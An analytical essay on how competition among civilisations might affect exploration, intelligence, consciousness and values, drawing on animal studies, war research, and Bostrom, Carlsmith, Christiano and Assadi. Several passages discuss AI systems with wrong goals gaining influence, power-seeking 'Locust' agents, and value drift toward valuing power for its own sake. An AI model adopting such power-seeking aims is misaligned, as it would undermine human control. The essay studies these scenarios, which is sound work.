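March simulated an organisation whose 50 members learned about a world with 30 features, each of which could take one of two values. The members adopted beliefs from a shared code, which was revised to reflect the beliefs of members who were more accurate than it was. When members adopted the code's beliefs slowly, everyone's beliefs ended up more accurate, because disagreements lasted long enough for the code's mistakes to be corrected. In another version, each feature had a 2% chance of changing in every period. Once all the members agreed, they stopped learning, and their beliefs eventually became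 no more accurate than guesses. Replacing about a tenth of them with newcomers each period prevented this. A civilisation whose settlements all agreed on how to defend themselves might likewise fail to notice that the threat had changed.

The simulation shows what can happen under simple rules, but it doesn't show what organisations usually do. March's analysis of competition is more directly relevant to selection. Suppose a civilisation's performance follows a bell curve, and its rivals destroy it if it falls more than two standard deviations below average, which happens about 2.3% of the time. If more experimentation doubles the spread of its results without changing their average, its chance of falling below that same threshold rises to about 16%. Its chance of a result equally far above average rises by the same amount.

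Experimenting therefore helps competitors who need to finish near the top and harms those who need to avoid finishing near the bottom. In a race for empty stars, the winner takes the star, so variable results can be an advantage. Once the stars are taken, survival mainly requires avoiding disaster, which favours reliable methods. This is a better reason to expect caution in a full galaxy than the fact that defence uses resources.

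Exploration may still survive under threat. March notes that weaker competitors may need to gamble to reach the top, which can force stronger ones to gamble as well. A large civilisation, unlike a small one, can also experiment in a few settlements while running the others conservatively, so that a failed experiment destroys only a small part of it.

### How fear changes foraging

Animals face a similar trade-off when they forage where predators hunt. Davidson, Avgar and colleagues, in *An integrated framework for unifying our understanding of nonconsumptive predation risk effects*, define an animal's fitness as its growth minus its losses to predators, much like the model above. They consider prey that can avoid predators by moving less, but then find less food. If predators are rare enough, the prey should ignore them. As predators become more common, the prey should move less, but this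 response levels off because an animal that hardly moves can't eat.

Their framework also predicts that prey should respond more to predators that lie in wait than to predators that roam, because staying still gives better protection against an ambush. The case of roaming predators resembles the top of the table above, where defence is too ineffective to be worth much. If the food lost and the safety gained both rise linearly with time spent hiding, the best choice is to hide all the time or not at all. Hiding part of the time is best if the animal can get nearly as much food in less time, or if each extra unit of safety is harder to obtain, as in the civilisation model.

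Those results are theoretical, but experiments have also shown that fear alone can harm animals. In *Perceived Predation Risk Reduces the Number of Offspring Songbirds Produce per Year*, Zanette, White and colleagues (2011) studied wild song sparrows on small islands in British Columbia. They protected every nest with netting and electric fences so that predators couldn't reach the eggs or chicks. Throughout a 130-day breeding season, they played recordings of predators, such as hawks and raccoons, to 12 females and recordings of harmless animals, such as geese and seals, to another 12.

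The females that heard predators produced 40% fewer offspring. They laid fewer eggs, fewer of the eggs hatched, and more of the chicks died. The parents nested in denser, thornier vegetation, fled from people sooner and brought food to their chicks less often.

A follow-up over three seasons and 104 territories suggests that the effect continues after the young leave the nest. Allen, Clinchy and Zanette (2022), in *Fear of predators in free-living wildlife reduces population growth over generations*, found that parents exposed to predator sounds produced 53% fewer young that survived to join the breeding population. They estimated that the exposed population would shrink by 9% a year while the unexposed one grew by 6%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. At those rates, the exposed population would be less than half the size of the unexposed one after five years.

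The sounds had no clear effect on the parents' own survival. Allen and colleagues explain that parents who can breed again do best by protecting themselves, even when this harms their current young. If civilisations responded similarly, threats might reduce their growth and long-term research while the people or machines in charge remained fairly safe. The sparrows also show that fear can use up a lot of resources without a single attack. Their caution normally makes sense, though, because predators usually take at least half of their young.

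A sparrow that makes fewer foraging trips gathers less food and probably less information, but these experiments measured foraging rather than exploration, and did not test what the birds learned. *Fear of Predators Suppresses Neurogenesis in the Brains of Wild Songbirds* (Witterick, Davidge and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to measuring learning. Six black-capped chickadees heard predator sounds over two days, and six others heard harmless sounds. A week later, males that had heard predators had 30% fewer dividing cells in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, than males that had not. Females showed no such difference. In a region involved in fear, birds of both sexes that had heard predators had 16% less of a marker of young neurons.

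New neurons can weaken old memories, so producing fewer of them may help a bird remember danger. Fear might therefore preserve what an animal knows but make it less able to learn something else. The study is weak evidence even about chickadees, because it included only 12 birds, with two males in one group and two females in the other.

It is also unclear how much these effects matter in the wild. Davidson and colleagues cite a review of research from 1990 to 2018 that found only three studies of how fear affected prey numbers in natural systems that researchers had not manipulated. The sparrow experiments are good evidence that a threat can suppress growth, but not of how often this happens.

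### War and human innovation

People can respond to danger by inventing things. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development ran one of the largest public programmes of applied research in American history. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions it funded and found that it helped create technology clusters across the country. High-tech businesses and employment also grew, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

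But war also changes what researchers look for. In a separate paper, Gross and Sampat explain that research in a crisis puts more weight on speed, coordination and redundancy (trying several approaches at once in case one fails) than ordinary research does. The wartime medical programme yielded antimalarial drugs, a flu vaccine and mass-produced penicillin. War greatly accelerated penicillin's development, but that work depended on Alexander Fleming's peacetime discovery of the drug in 1928. In March's terms, much of the wartime work was the exploitation of earlier exploration.

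A complete accounting would include what scientists and engineers would have done without the war. The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war, as firms switched to unfamiliar products and dealt with shortages. The United States was also unusually safe for wartime research because most of the fighting happened elsewhere. Its experience therefore supports the claim that a threat can speed up useful invention for a few years, but it is weak evidence about a civilisation that has to guard its borders for a million years.

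A longer-lasting rivalry could still encourage learning. *Against the Empire* quotes David Hume, who thought that nothing favoured learning more than a group of neighbouring, independent states linked by trade and politics. Such states try to outdo one another, and their "mutual jealousy" makes them scrutinise each other's ideas. An authority or fashion that stifles thought in one state may not reach the next. If Hume was right, an empire that ended all competition could be worse for exploration than a group of rival states.

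However, Hume's states traded and read each other's books. Civilisations hiding from one another would be jealous but would not exchange ideas. Neighbours a few light years apart might exchange discoveries even while preparing for war, although they would have good reason to keep the most useful ones secret.

### Turning inward without a threat

Some writers expect advanced civilisations to stop expanding even if nobody threatens them. The futurist John Smart proposes in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space". Messerly (2016), in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”*, describes this as a move towards ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computation, ending in something like a black hole. They would still explore, but by computing rather than travelling, and would disappear from view.

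Smart compares the process to the development of an embryo, which follows nearly the same course every time. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), he calls civilisations that remain in ordinary space "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare. But embryos develop reliably because selection has shaped their genes over many generations, and nobody has identified a comparable process that would make all civilisations develop the same way. As with hiding, a single exception that kept expanding could outweigh all the rest.

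*Against the Empire* offers a less extreme version. Ćirković contrasts the "empire-state", which keeps expanding, with the "city-state", which stays compact and uses its resources ever more efficiently. Signal delays would make a city-state less efficient if it grew beyond a certain size. A small city-state could still have enough energy for a very long time. Fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, and Ćirković says the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much.

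Ćirković expects a city-state to monitor the Galaxy closely with telescopes and tiny probes, for both research and safety, as ancient Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad. He suggests that its culture might follow the historian Steven Dick's Intelligence Principle, the idea that maintaining and improving knowledge is the main force in cultural evolution. If so, a civilisation could explore a great deal while expanding very little. But the principle doesn't explain why civilisations that pursue knowledge would outlast the others.

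Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes another route to the same outcome, proposed by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum. Large-scale expansion might be impossible to sustain, so most surviving civilisations would be compact and would spread slowly if at all. The city-state would then result from selection rather than preference. There would also be fewer wars over territory, since fewer civilisations would try to take any.

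If expansion can be sustained, efficiency alone wouldn't protect a city-state. A city-state that gets ten times the usual energy from one star has no more than a neighbour that uses ten stars in the ordinary way, and a neighbour with a thousand stars could adopt the same methods. Ćirković mentions a suggestion that efficient city-states might hold back would-be empire-builders. They would have to notice the expansion early and act before the empire had far more resources than they did.

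## What competition would do to minds and values

Selection could also change the minds that decide how a civilisation spends its resources. It might preserve intelligence but not consciousness, because a machine could perhaps plan a war without feeling anything. Or conscious beings might survive but all spend their lives on tedious work, which would leave little worth valuing.

The evidence is strongest for intelligence, since biologists can measure fossil skulls and breed animals for larger brains. The arguments about consciousness and values are mostly philosophical.

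### Does rivalry make minds more intelligent?

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so it must have brought our ancestors large benefits. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that they needed it mainly to deal with one another rather than to find food, because rivals would try to outwit them. The biologist Richard Alexander later proposed that once humans could cope with predators and hunger, the main threat came from other groups of humans. Any improvement in planning or forming alliances then forced rivals to improve too.

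Some evidence supports this. Robin Dunbar found in 1992 that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Bailey and Geary (2009) compared 175 fossil skulls, between 10,000 and 1.9 million years old, with estimates of climate and population density. Density predicted brain size better than anything else they measured, as we'd expect if people were competing with their neighbours.

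Rivalry was probably one of several causes of large brains, and other studies suggest that food was another. DeCasien, Williams and Higham examined more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same weight. In 2018, González-Forero and Gardner modelled how large a brain would evolve under different pressures, given the energy it uses. Their model best reproduced human brains when about 60% of the challenges came from the environment, 30% from cooperating with others against it, and only 10% from competition between groups.

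Experiments on guppies show more directly that danger can favour intelligence despite its drawbacks. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred lines of guppies whose brains differed in size by about 9%. The large-brained females learned better but had smaller guts and fewer offspring. The researchers later put both kinds in artificial streams with a predatory fish for five months. Large-brained females were 13.5% more likely to survive, although brain size made no clear difference to males. Whether a larger brain was an overall advantage would therefore depend on how many predators there were.

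### Intelligence as a trait that can be lost

If selection favours intelligence only while it is useful, intelligence might eventually disappear. In *Permanence*, a 2005 essay named after a novel by Karl Schroeder, Ćirković examines the novel's suggestion that every civilisation loses its intelligence this way.

In Schroeder's account, conscious thought helps a species deal with situations it hasn't mastered. Once it masters a skill, the skill becomes instinctive, as throwing has for humans. A species that spreads to many worlds also adapts to each of them, until some of its descendants can live there without tools. Those who still rely on technology need a working society to maintain it, and over millions of years every society has wars and breakdowns. Descendants who need no technology don't depend on a society in this way, just as a crocodile only has to swim and eat, so they gradually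 replace the others.

In the novel, the conscious spacefarers can always come back and easily retake a world from their simpler descendants, which limits how far this applies to civilisations with rivals. Intelligence is lost only where no intelligent competitors remain. By this reasoning, contested borders would preserve intelligence, while a long peace might not. If defence were automatic and used few resources, a civilisation could keep its stars for a hundred million years with machines that nobody needed to understand. Lineages that saved resources by giving up unused abilities would gradually replace the others, and might then be helpless against a new kind of threat.

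Island animals provide some evidence for this. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on Majorca for about five million years without large predators. Köhler and Moyà-Solà (2004) reported that its brain was about half the size of a similar-sized mainland relative's. Weston and Lister (2009) found that the brains of Madagascar's extinct dwarf hippos were up to 30% smaller than expected for a mainland hippo scaled down to the same size.

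But islands don't always have this effect. Sayol and colleagues compared 1,931 bird species in 2018 and found that birds on oceanic islands tend to have larger brains than their mainland relatives. A bird that can't easily leave when conditions change may need to be more adaptable. An isolated civilisation might likewise stay intelligent if its surroundings were unpredictable enough.

Domestic animals also tend to have smaller brains than their wild ancestors. Balcarcel and colleagues (2021) found that cattle have brains about 26% smaller than those of aurochs, after allowing for body size, and that cattle bred for bullfighting have larger brains than dairy cattle. Mink that escaped from fur farms in Poland regained almost all of their lost brain size within about 50 generations, according to Pohle and colleagues (2023). However, brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, and breeders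 select for tameness, which may itself affect the brain.

Ćirković objects to Schroeder's argument because an advanced civilisation could foresee the danger and build layers of safeguards, each ready to take over if the others failed. If ten independent safeguards each had a 10% chance of failing in a century, and the civilisation repaired them every century, all ten would fail together about once in a trillion years. But a single decision to stop maintaining them could remove them all. Competition might encourage that decision, since safeguards that are never needed look wasteful.

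In *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov (2005) judge the hypothesis "ultimately quite unlikely". They suggest that intelligence is more a general ability to adapt than an adaptation to one environment, which makes it more useful when conditions change. They also doubt that a civilisation could ever master everything, because Gödel's theorem implies that even mathematics is inexhaustible. But selection favours only knowledge that helps those who have it, and a civilisation could run out of useful things to learn much sooner.

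They also object that declining civilisations should leave ruins. A swarm of solar collectors would probably long outlast its builders, yet astronomers have found none nearby. This is a good reason to doubt that Schroeder's process explains why we see no signs of other civilisations, because nearly all of them would have to decline before building anything so conspicuous. The absence of ruins doesn't show that intelligence would usually last for a billion years.

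### How intelligent must a replicator be?

Simple replicators might also displace intelligent ones. Viruses kill people despite having no intelligence. The palaeontologist David Raup suggested in 1987 that animals on other planets might evolve radio communication through natural selection alone. If evolution can produce an ability we associate with advanced technology, intelligence may be less necessary than it seems.

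In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a November 2025 conversation, Joe Carlsmith argues that real locusts and cancers are poor models for a power-seeking civilisation because they are short-sighted. A cancer, for example, kills its host and dies with it. Anything that tried to take over the universe would have to build excellent spaceships, which he expects to require superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond human level. The interviewer added that the most effective machinery would probably be complicated, with specialised parts and factories to make them, rather than a uniform goo.

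An audience member at Carlsmith's July 2025 talk suggested that a superintelligence could design a simple, fast-growing blight and release it in every galaxy it reached. Something mindless would then control most of the matter. Carlsmith replied that this would depend on whether the blight had to fight intelligent opponents or solve new problems. It might do well against its current competitors but fail against a new one. He also doubted that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

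This suggests that rivalry would preserve a good deal of intelligence somewhere, though not necessarily in most machines. A self-replicating probe might need sophisticated planning only when it met something unexpected. If designers could store that ability in a few places and copy it when necessary, the other machines could be very simple.

### Bostrom's outsourcers

Keeping intelligence wouldn't necessarily keep anyone who could experience or enjoy it. Bostrom illustrates this with a scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers. It starts with uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind on a computer, and proceeds as follows:

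1. Some people upload themselves and make many copies.
2. Engineers learn to separate minds into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules taken from different minds.
3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they are more productive and become more common.
4. Uploads find that hiring a specialist module is cheaper than doing their own arithmetic. They later hire others to put their thoughts into words, and even to make decisions about their personal lives.
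5. Some uploads prefer to do things for themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time they lose out to the others.

Competition could produce a society of enormous wealth and technical ability that contains nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom compares its large structures with companies and states, which we usually assume have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. The structures in this society might not contain any people.

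The scenario depends on modules that work well in many combinations. If a mathematics module had to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to a particular decision-maker, a complete mind might remain the most efficient unit. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it. Human minds may be efficient only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy parts of themselves or exchange large amounts of data.

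Distance could keep minds more self-contained. A habitat nine light years from its neighbours can't outsource its arithmetic to them, since each answer would take 18 years to arrive. But a habitat large enough to contain thousands of modules could have its own outsourcing economy, so scattering would limit the size of such economies without preventing them.

### All work and no play

In Bostrom's second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious, but humour, love, games, art and friendship have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete. Life consists of "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

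Bostrom defends this possibility by arguing that people today live in an unusual period. If humans had evolved to maximise their offspring under modern conditions, many would be eager to donate to sperm and egg banks. Instead, people in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Human reproduction is also slow. Economies have therefore grown faster than populations, which has made people richer and given them time for other things.

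Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If an upload and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be about a million of them after 20 days and a billion after 30. No economy could grow that fast, so unless something limited copying, average income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to run. Any upload that spent part of its income on music would then have less to spend on copies.

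Bostrom considers the reply that useless behaviour can be useful as a signal. A peacock's huge tail shows that he is healthy enough to survive with it, and a good joke may show that its teller is intelligent. He gives three reasons why this might not save the things we value:

- Many displays in nature help animals attract mates, but uploads could reproduce without mating.
- Advanced minds might have cheaper ways to prove their qualities, such as allowing an auditor to inspect them directly. A bank already learns more from a customer's accounts than from an expensive watch.
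- Some displays have little value in themselves. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, in north-western North America, competed for status partly by destroying their own wealth.

Displays might last longer between hostile civilisations than within one, because neither side would let the other inspect its defences. But they would probably be displays of military strength, which would not help preserve music or friendship. For example, a civilisation might disassemble a planet to show what its lasers could do.

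Bostrom also distinguishes two ways that agents who keep their leisure and consciousness could lose. They might go extinct, or they might survive with a shrinking share of total resources. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources, and one grows by 1% a century while the other grows by 2%. After 100,000 years, the slower group would have about 21,000 times its original resources but only one part in 19,000 of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster because of what the rest of the resources could have supported. The slower group itself might live well, provided that its neighbours didn't use their larger share to conquer it.

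### Minds without human features

Moravec describes a more gradual change, in which uploaded people give up their human features one by one. They live in the market of machines described earlier and must earn the memory and computing time they use.

An uploaded person would start at a disadvantage, which Moravec compares to that of a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. Human minds need bodily sensations, and people floating in a dark, silent tank begin to hallucinate after about 12 hours. An upload would therefore need a simulated body and surroundings. Moravec estimates that a mind equivalent to a human brain would fit into 10¹⁵ bits of memory, but that a body and immediate environment might take a thousand times as much. The upload would also have to translate everything it dealt with into something familiar, such as treasure chests for data or gold coins for accounts.

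Uploads could first save resources by simulating only the details of the body that the mind notices. They could then replace the parts of the mind that interpret sights and sounds. They would still be less efficient than the machines around them, so they might buy replacements for their innermost mental processes too. Each purchase might seem sensible, but the resulting mind could "in no sense be considered any longer human".

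Moravec's estimate probably exaggerates the savings. It gives each of a million people in a simulated city separate surroundings, although they could share most of the streets and buildings. He thinks a few humans might earn a living by making art with a human flavour. But even a small disadvantage would matter if the competition lasted long enough.

Unlike Bostrom's outsourcers, Moravec's machines might all be conscious, since he is willing to say that even a chess program has a kind of consciousness, made up purely of chess. On that view, competition would eliminate human experience, but other kinds of experience would remain. Most people would probably want more evidence before attributing experiences to a chess program.

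### Would the winners be conscious?

In the Forethought conversation, Carlsmith defends the possibility of conscious machines with a thought experiment. Suppose you discovered that your brain was a computer made of gold, and engineers replaced it piece by piece with silver parts that ran the same program. You would behave exactly as before, and when you examined your own mind, you would conclude that you were conscious through the same process. Since that process doesn't depend on whether your brain is gold, it would be strange if the replacement made your conclusion false.

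Real brains may not be easy to copy, because their cells depend on particular molecules. One is ATP, which supplies them with energy, and replacing it might mean redesigning the whole system. Carlsmith thinks the arguments that consciousness requires biology are weak, though he takes seriously the objection that a simulated brain might not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

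If he is right, replacing biological minds with machines wouldn't necessarily eliminate consciousness. But the silver brain stays conscious because it runs the same program, and competition would change the program. Whether consciousness survived would then depend on whether the most efficient programs were also conscious.

Carlsmith regards it as an open question whether competition would eliminate consciousness. Consciousness may come with any mind that can model the world and itself, in which case a competitor couldn't get rid of it without losing useful abilities. Or it may depend on one particular way of organising a mind, which a more efficient design could replace.

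Schroeder's idea that mastered skills become automatic supports the second possibility. People can walk or drive a familiar route with little conscious attention, and a civilisation might eventually run its factories the same way. Rivalry would slow this, because an intelligent opponent keeps creating situations that nobody has mastered. But responding to a new situation requires flexible thought, and we don't know that flexible thought requires consciousness.

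### The strategy-stealing assumption

Even if humans or uploads could not compete, their values might survive. Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect a child. The guard serves the parent's values, and the child is safer without having to fight. A civilisation could similarly let efficient machines do its work and fighting, and use the resources they won to support art, friendship or biological life. Bostrom's and Moravec's stories would then apply mainly to the machines.

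Machines working for good values might do as well as machines working for bad ones. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which AI systems with the wrong goals controlled 1% of resources and humans controlled the other 99%. If humans could copy whatever strategy the AI systems used to gain influence, they might expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-term future.

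The name comes from a proof that, in certain two-player games where having an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

The argument about values is looser, because competing civilisations don't start in identical positions. It relies on resources being useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants paperclips can build the same probes, weapons and factories as one that wants happy lives, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians could copy their rivals in the race for territory.

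In 2025 Carlsmith listed several ways the assumption might fail. His main example is Locusts, which value growth and consumption for their own sake. Suppose that burning 90% of the resources in each galaxy allowed a civilisation to spread 1% faster. Locusts would do it. A civilisation that started far away and refused to copy them would lose little, since a 1% advantage in speed brings only about 3% more territory. But if both started from the same place, the Locusts would tend to arrive first everywhere. Their rival could keep up by burning resources too, but that would leave it only a tenth of what it won to use for other purposes.

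These numbers are invented, and Sandberg's calculations suggest that burning a galaxy would add little speed. Locusts may therefore have a larger advantage in an arms race, where extra resources can keep helping.

Moral constraints might also be a disadvantage. A civilisation that refused to lie, steal or attack first would have fewer strategies available than one that would do anything. In the Forethought conversation, Carlsmith adds that the most efficient political system might exploit its workers and make them suffer. A civilisation that cared about preventing suffering could copy that system only by causing suffering. The recent success of liberal societies does not reassure him, because a couple of centuries is a very short test of which political systems compete best.

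Good values may also require a civilisation to protect things that are easy to destroy. A living forest, or a city of biological people who don't want to be scanned, can't move constantly or keep copies elsewhere, as machines can. Protecting such places would take extra resources, and enemies could threaten them to extract concessions. A civilisation that valued only some abstract pattern of computation would be much harder to blackmail.

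Agents that think less carefully might also gain an advantage. An agent that never considers whether its plans are wrong can launch its probes while another is still deliberating. The delay would matter little without rivals, but a rival could use that time to claim everything nearby.

Carlsmith admits that his argument is partly unfair, because he can choose whichever values would beat good ones. The Locusts are an extreme case, designed to want exactly what everyone else wants to avoid. Other bad values might have disadvantages. For example, an empire devoted to its emperor must protect the emperor, and a religious civilisation might refuse to use certain technologies. The assumption is very unlikely to hold against every possible set of values, but it might hold against those that actually arise.

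### The cost of staying the same

A civilisation that wants to keep its goals must use some of its resources to prevent value drift, the unintended change of those goals over time. One that doesn't mind what its descendants want can save those resources.

Simple copying errors take few resources to prevent, but Bostrom points out that goals can change in other ways. People change as they learn and grow older, and new abilities can combine with old ones in ways nobody predicted. Preventing every such change might require a completely static society that bans experiments and improvements, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself. The main drawback of keeping values stable could therefore be that a society explores less.

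As a less drastic safeguard, Bostrom suggests that an upload could copy itself before changing its own mind and give the copy power to reverse the change. The copy would watch the altered version for a while and decide whether the upload's earlier self would have approved. This might work well for one improvement at a time, but it would be harder to use over a million years. A copy that stayed the same might no longer understand what it was judging, and if the copy kept learning, its values could drift too.

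Selection would also give drift some direction. Carlsmith worries that agents who at first want things such as power and growth only as a means to something else may start to value them for their own sake. If this makes the agents slightly more competitive, selection will favour it. A civilisation could gradually become more like Locusts even if no one designed it to.

Discovering moral truths wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Even if such truths exist, and any superintelligence would recognise them and feel some motivation to act on them, Carlsmith points out that selection could weaken that motivation if it got in the way of gaining power. He imagines a branch of mathematics in which being wrong made people more powerful. Selection for intelligence would generally improve their mathematics, but enough selection for power would produce minds that got that branch wrong.

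### What might survive

The interviewer in the Forethought conversation also raised Shulman's plan of competing first and enjoying the results later, imagining peaceful gardeners who build factories to keep up with a fast-growing rival, secure some territory and then return to their gardens. Carlsmith agreed that this would often work, as long as competing didn't destroy too much of what the gardeners wanted to use later.

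As with the Eudaimonians, the plan fails if guarding the territory takes most of its resources indefinitely. Bostrom raises a similar worry about agents that stay competitive by permanently suppressing their taste for a good life. If they suppress it for a billion years, still having it makes little practical difference.

A process that creates something valuable can later destroy it. Carlsmith illustrates this with a story about fish, in response to some people who take comfort from the fact that competition has already produced humans and everything they value. Small fish give rise to medium-sized ones, which may be glad that the process went this far. If it continues, though, it will produce big fish that eat the medium-sized ones.

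Carlsmith thinks a world of unlimited competition might be less bleak than its critics assume. Its inhabitants would understand the universe extremely well and have remarkable technology. Competitors would have to keep learning as long as their rivals did. Some of them might be conscious, and since cooperation is often useful, something like friendship could survive. He is more doubtful about kindness to the weak, who have little to offer in return, and about beauty, since efficient things such as missiles and factories are not especially beautiful. He compares such a future to nature today, which contains both wonderful and terrible things.

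He has also come to regret the word "locusts", because it makes these agents sound like pests. Many real agents would probably fall between the extremes, valuing growth for its own sake but other things too.

Competition might also preserve variety. If no strategy beats all the others, several can last by keeping one another in check. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. The first produced a poison that killed the second, the second grew faster than the third, and the third resisted the poison and grew faster than the first. All three survived when the bacteria lived on a surface and competed only with their neighbours, but only the resistant strain survived when the researchers mixed them in a flask.

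Civilisations separated by light years would compete mainly with their neighbours, as bacteria growing on a surface do. Distance could therefore prevent the most competitive kind of mind from taking over everywhere. But variety alone wouldn't make a world good, since three strains of bacteria can poison and outgrow one another indefinitely without any of them having a life worth living.

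## Cooperation, central authority and internal policing

If competition threatens what civilisations value, they might agree to limit it, or a single power might suppress it. Carlsmith points out that agreement could solve only part of the problem, because ordinary rivals in an arms race would both gain by disarming together, but Locusts would gain nothing from holding back. He is fairly optimistic that ordinary rivals could learn to avoid such races. He considers Locusts a harder problem, because others would have to prevent anyone from creating them or stop them before they became powerful.

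### Why rational rivals fight

Even ordinary rivals often fail to agree. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war destroys things both sides want.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates the puzzle with a strong country that has an 80% chance of beating a weak one. Suppose two civilisations with the same odds dispute 100 star systems, and each would lose the equivalent of ten systems by fighting. The strong side can expect 70 systems from a war (80 minus 10) and the weak side 10 (20 minus 10). Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave the strong side more than 70 systems but fewer than 90 to war.

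Fearon finds two main reasons why rational rivals might miss such a deal. The first is that they may have private information about their own strength and determination. If the weak side wrongly believes it has an even chance of winning, it expects 40 systems from a war, so it won't give up more than 60, while the strong side won't accept fewer than 70. Announcing its strength won't solve the strong side's problem, because a bluffing opponent would make the same announcement. Proving it can be dangerous, since a country that revealed where it hid its missiles would make them easier to destroy. Information sent between stars would also be years out of date when it arrived, even if it were honest.

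Rivals may also be unable to commit to a bargain. Once the strong side has 80 systems, it can use them to build more weapons and demand the remaining 20, so the weak side may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. No authority above human states forces them to keep their promises, and a promise between civilisations might have to bind their successors for millions of years.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes over prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, are really commitment problems rather than a third reason for war. Two claimants could avoid fighting by drawing lots, weighted by their chances of winning a war, but the loser might then fight anyway.

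The same arithmetic helps explain why Locusts are different. The range of divisions both sides would accept is as wide as their combined losses from war, which are 20 systems in the example. If one side enjoyed the war as much as the other suffered from it, the range would shrink to zero. However, Locusts that mainly wanted to consume as much as possible might still accept a border to avoid losing stars, even if they would never agree to stop burning the stars on their own side.

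### Three ways to escape competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that humanity should farm.

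Assadi examines three conditions that could prevent this from happening again: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong defensive advantage.

A world government could ban practices that help their users compete but make the world worse. It might form gradually, as national elites merged and gave more power to international bodies. These bodies now have little power to coerce anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it thinks is building weapons, but it can't invade.

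A world government might also come from conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. But several countries' growth might accelerate at the same time, and nuclear weapons can let a small country resist a much larger one. No state has ruled the whole world. Even one that did so for a million years before breaking up would have governed for only a small part of the future.

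Independent powers can sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves. A fisher would presumably notice at once if someone else was in their assigned spot, whereas a civilisation might not learn of a violation for thousands of years.

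Technology might make up for some of this difference. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader was, and rivals might use cryptography to prove a fact about a weapon without revealing how to defeat it. They could deposit money that they would lose by breaking a treaty. They might also build a "treaty bot" together, a robot that enforced their agreement.

Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't sabotaged the robot. A 2015 programming contest shows how hard this could be. Contestants had to write software for verifying nuclear warheads and hide a flaw in it that would let a country cheat. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead. Assadi thinks it is too early to assume that future technology will favour honesty over deception.

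A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because each group could live as it liked without losing its territory. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. That protection ended when navigation improved, and a civilisation that relies on distance could lose its protection in the same way. Assadi adds that people might have to give up a lot now to reach a position they could defend, and they may not be willing to.

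If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each of these probabilities were 50%, the result would be 12.5%. To get it below 1%, someone would need to be about 78% confident of each condition in turn, given that the earlier ones had failed. Assadi doesn't give an estimate but concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future would be "a serious mistake".

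That conclusion is modest and seems right. The true probability could be well above the minimum, because a world government might exist without using its power to control competition, and any of the three conditions might not last. It could also be lower if humanity is likely to go extinct first, which Assadi corrects for separately.

### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Bostrom goes further than Assadi and argues that only a singleton could control evolution. He considers how a society might protect minds that enjoy their lives against more efficient competitors, such as the mindless modules in his outsourcing scenario. He thinks banning the competitors wouldn't be enough, because some people today would gladly copy themselves and give up their leisure. Society would have to change what succeeds, for example by taxing outsourcing and using the money to support conscious minds.

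Individuals would be unlikely to contribute to this voluntarily. Even if a million people all wanted conscious minds to exist in the distant future, each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would be tempted to leave it to the others.

A single country could impose the tax, but it would then be less productive than its neighbours. Selection would stop among the minds inside its borders and act between countries instead. The country would eventually lose to its less generous rivals, or foresee this and abolish the tax. A singleton could keep the tax indefinitely because it would have no rivals.

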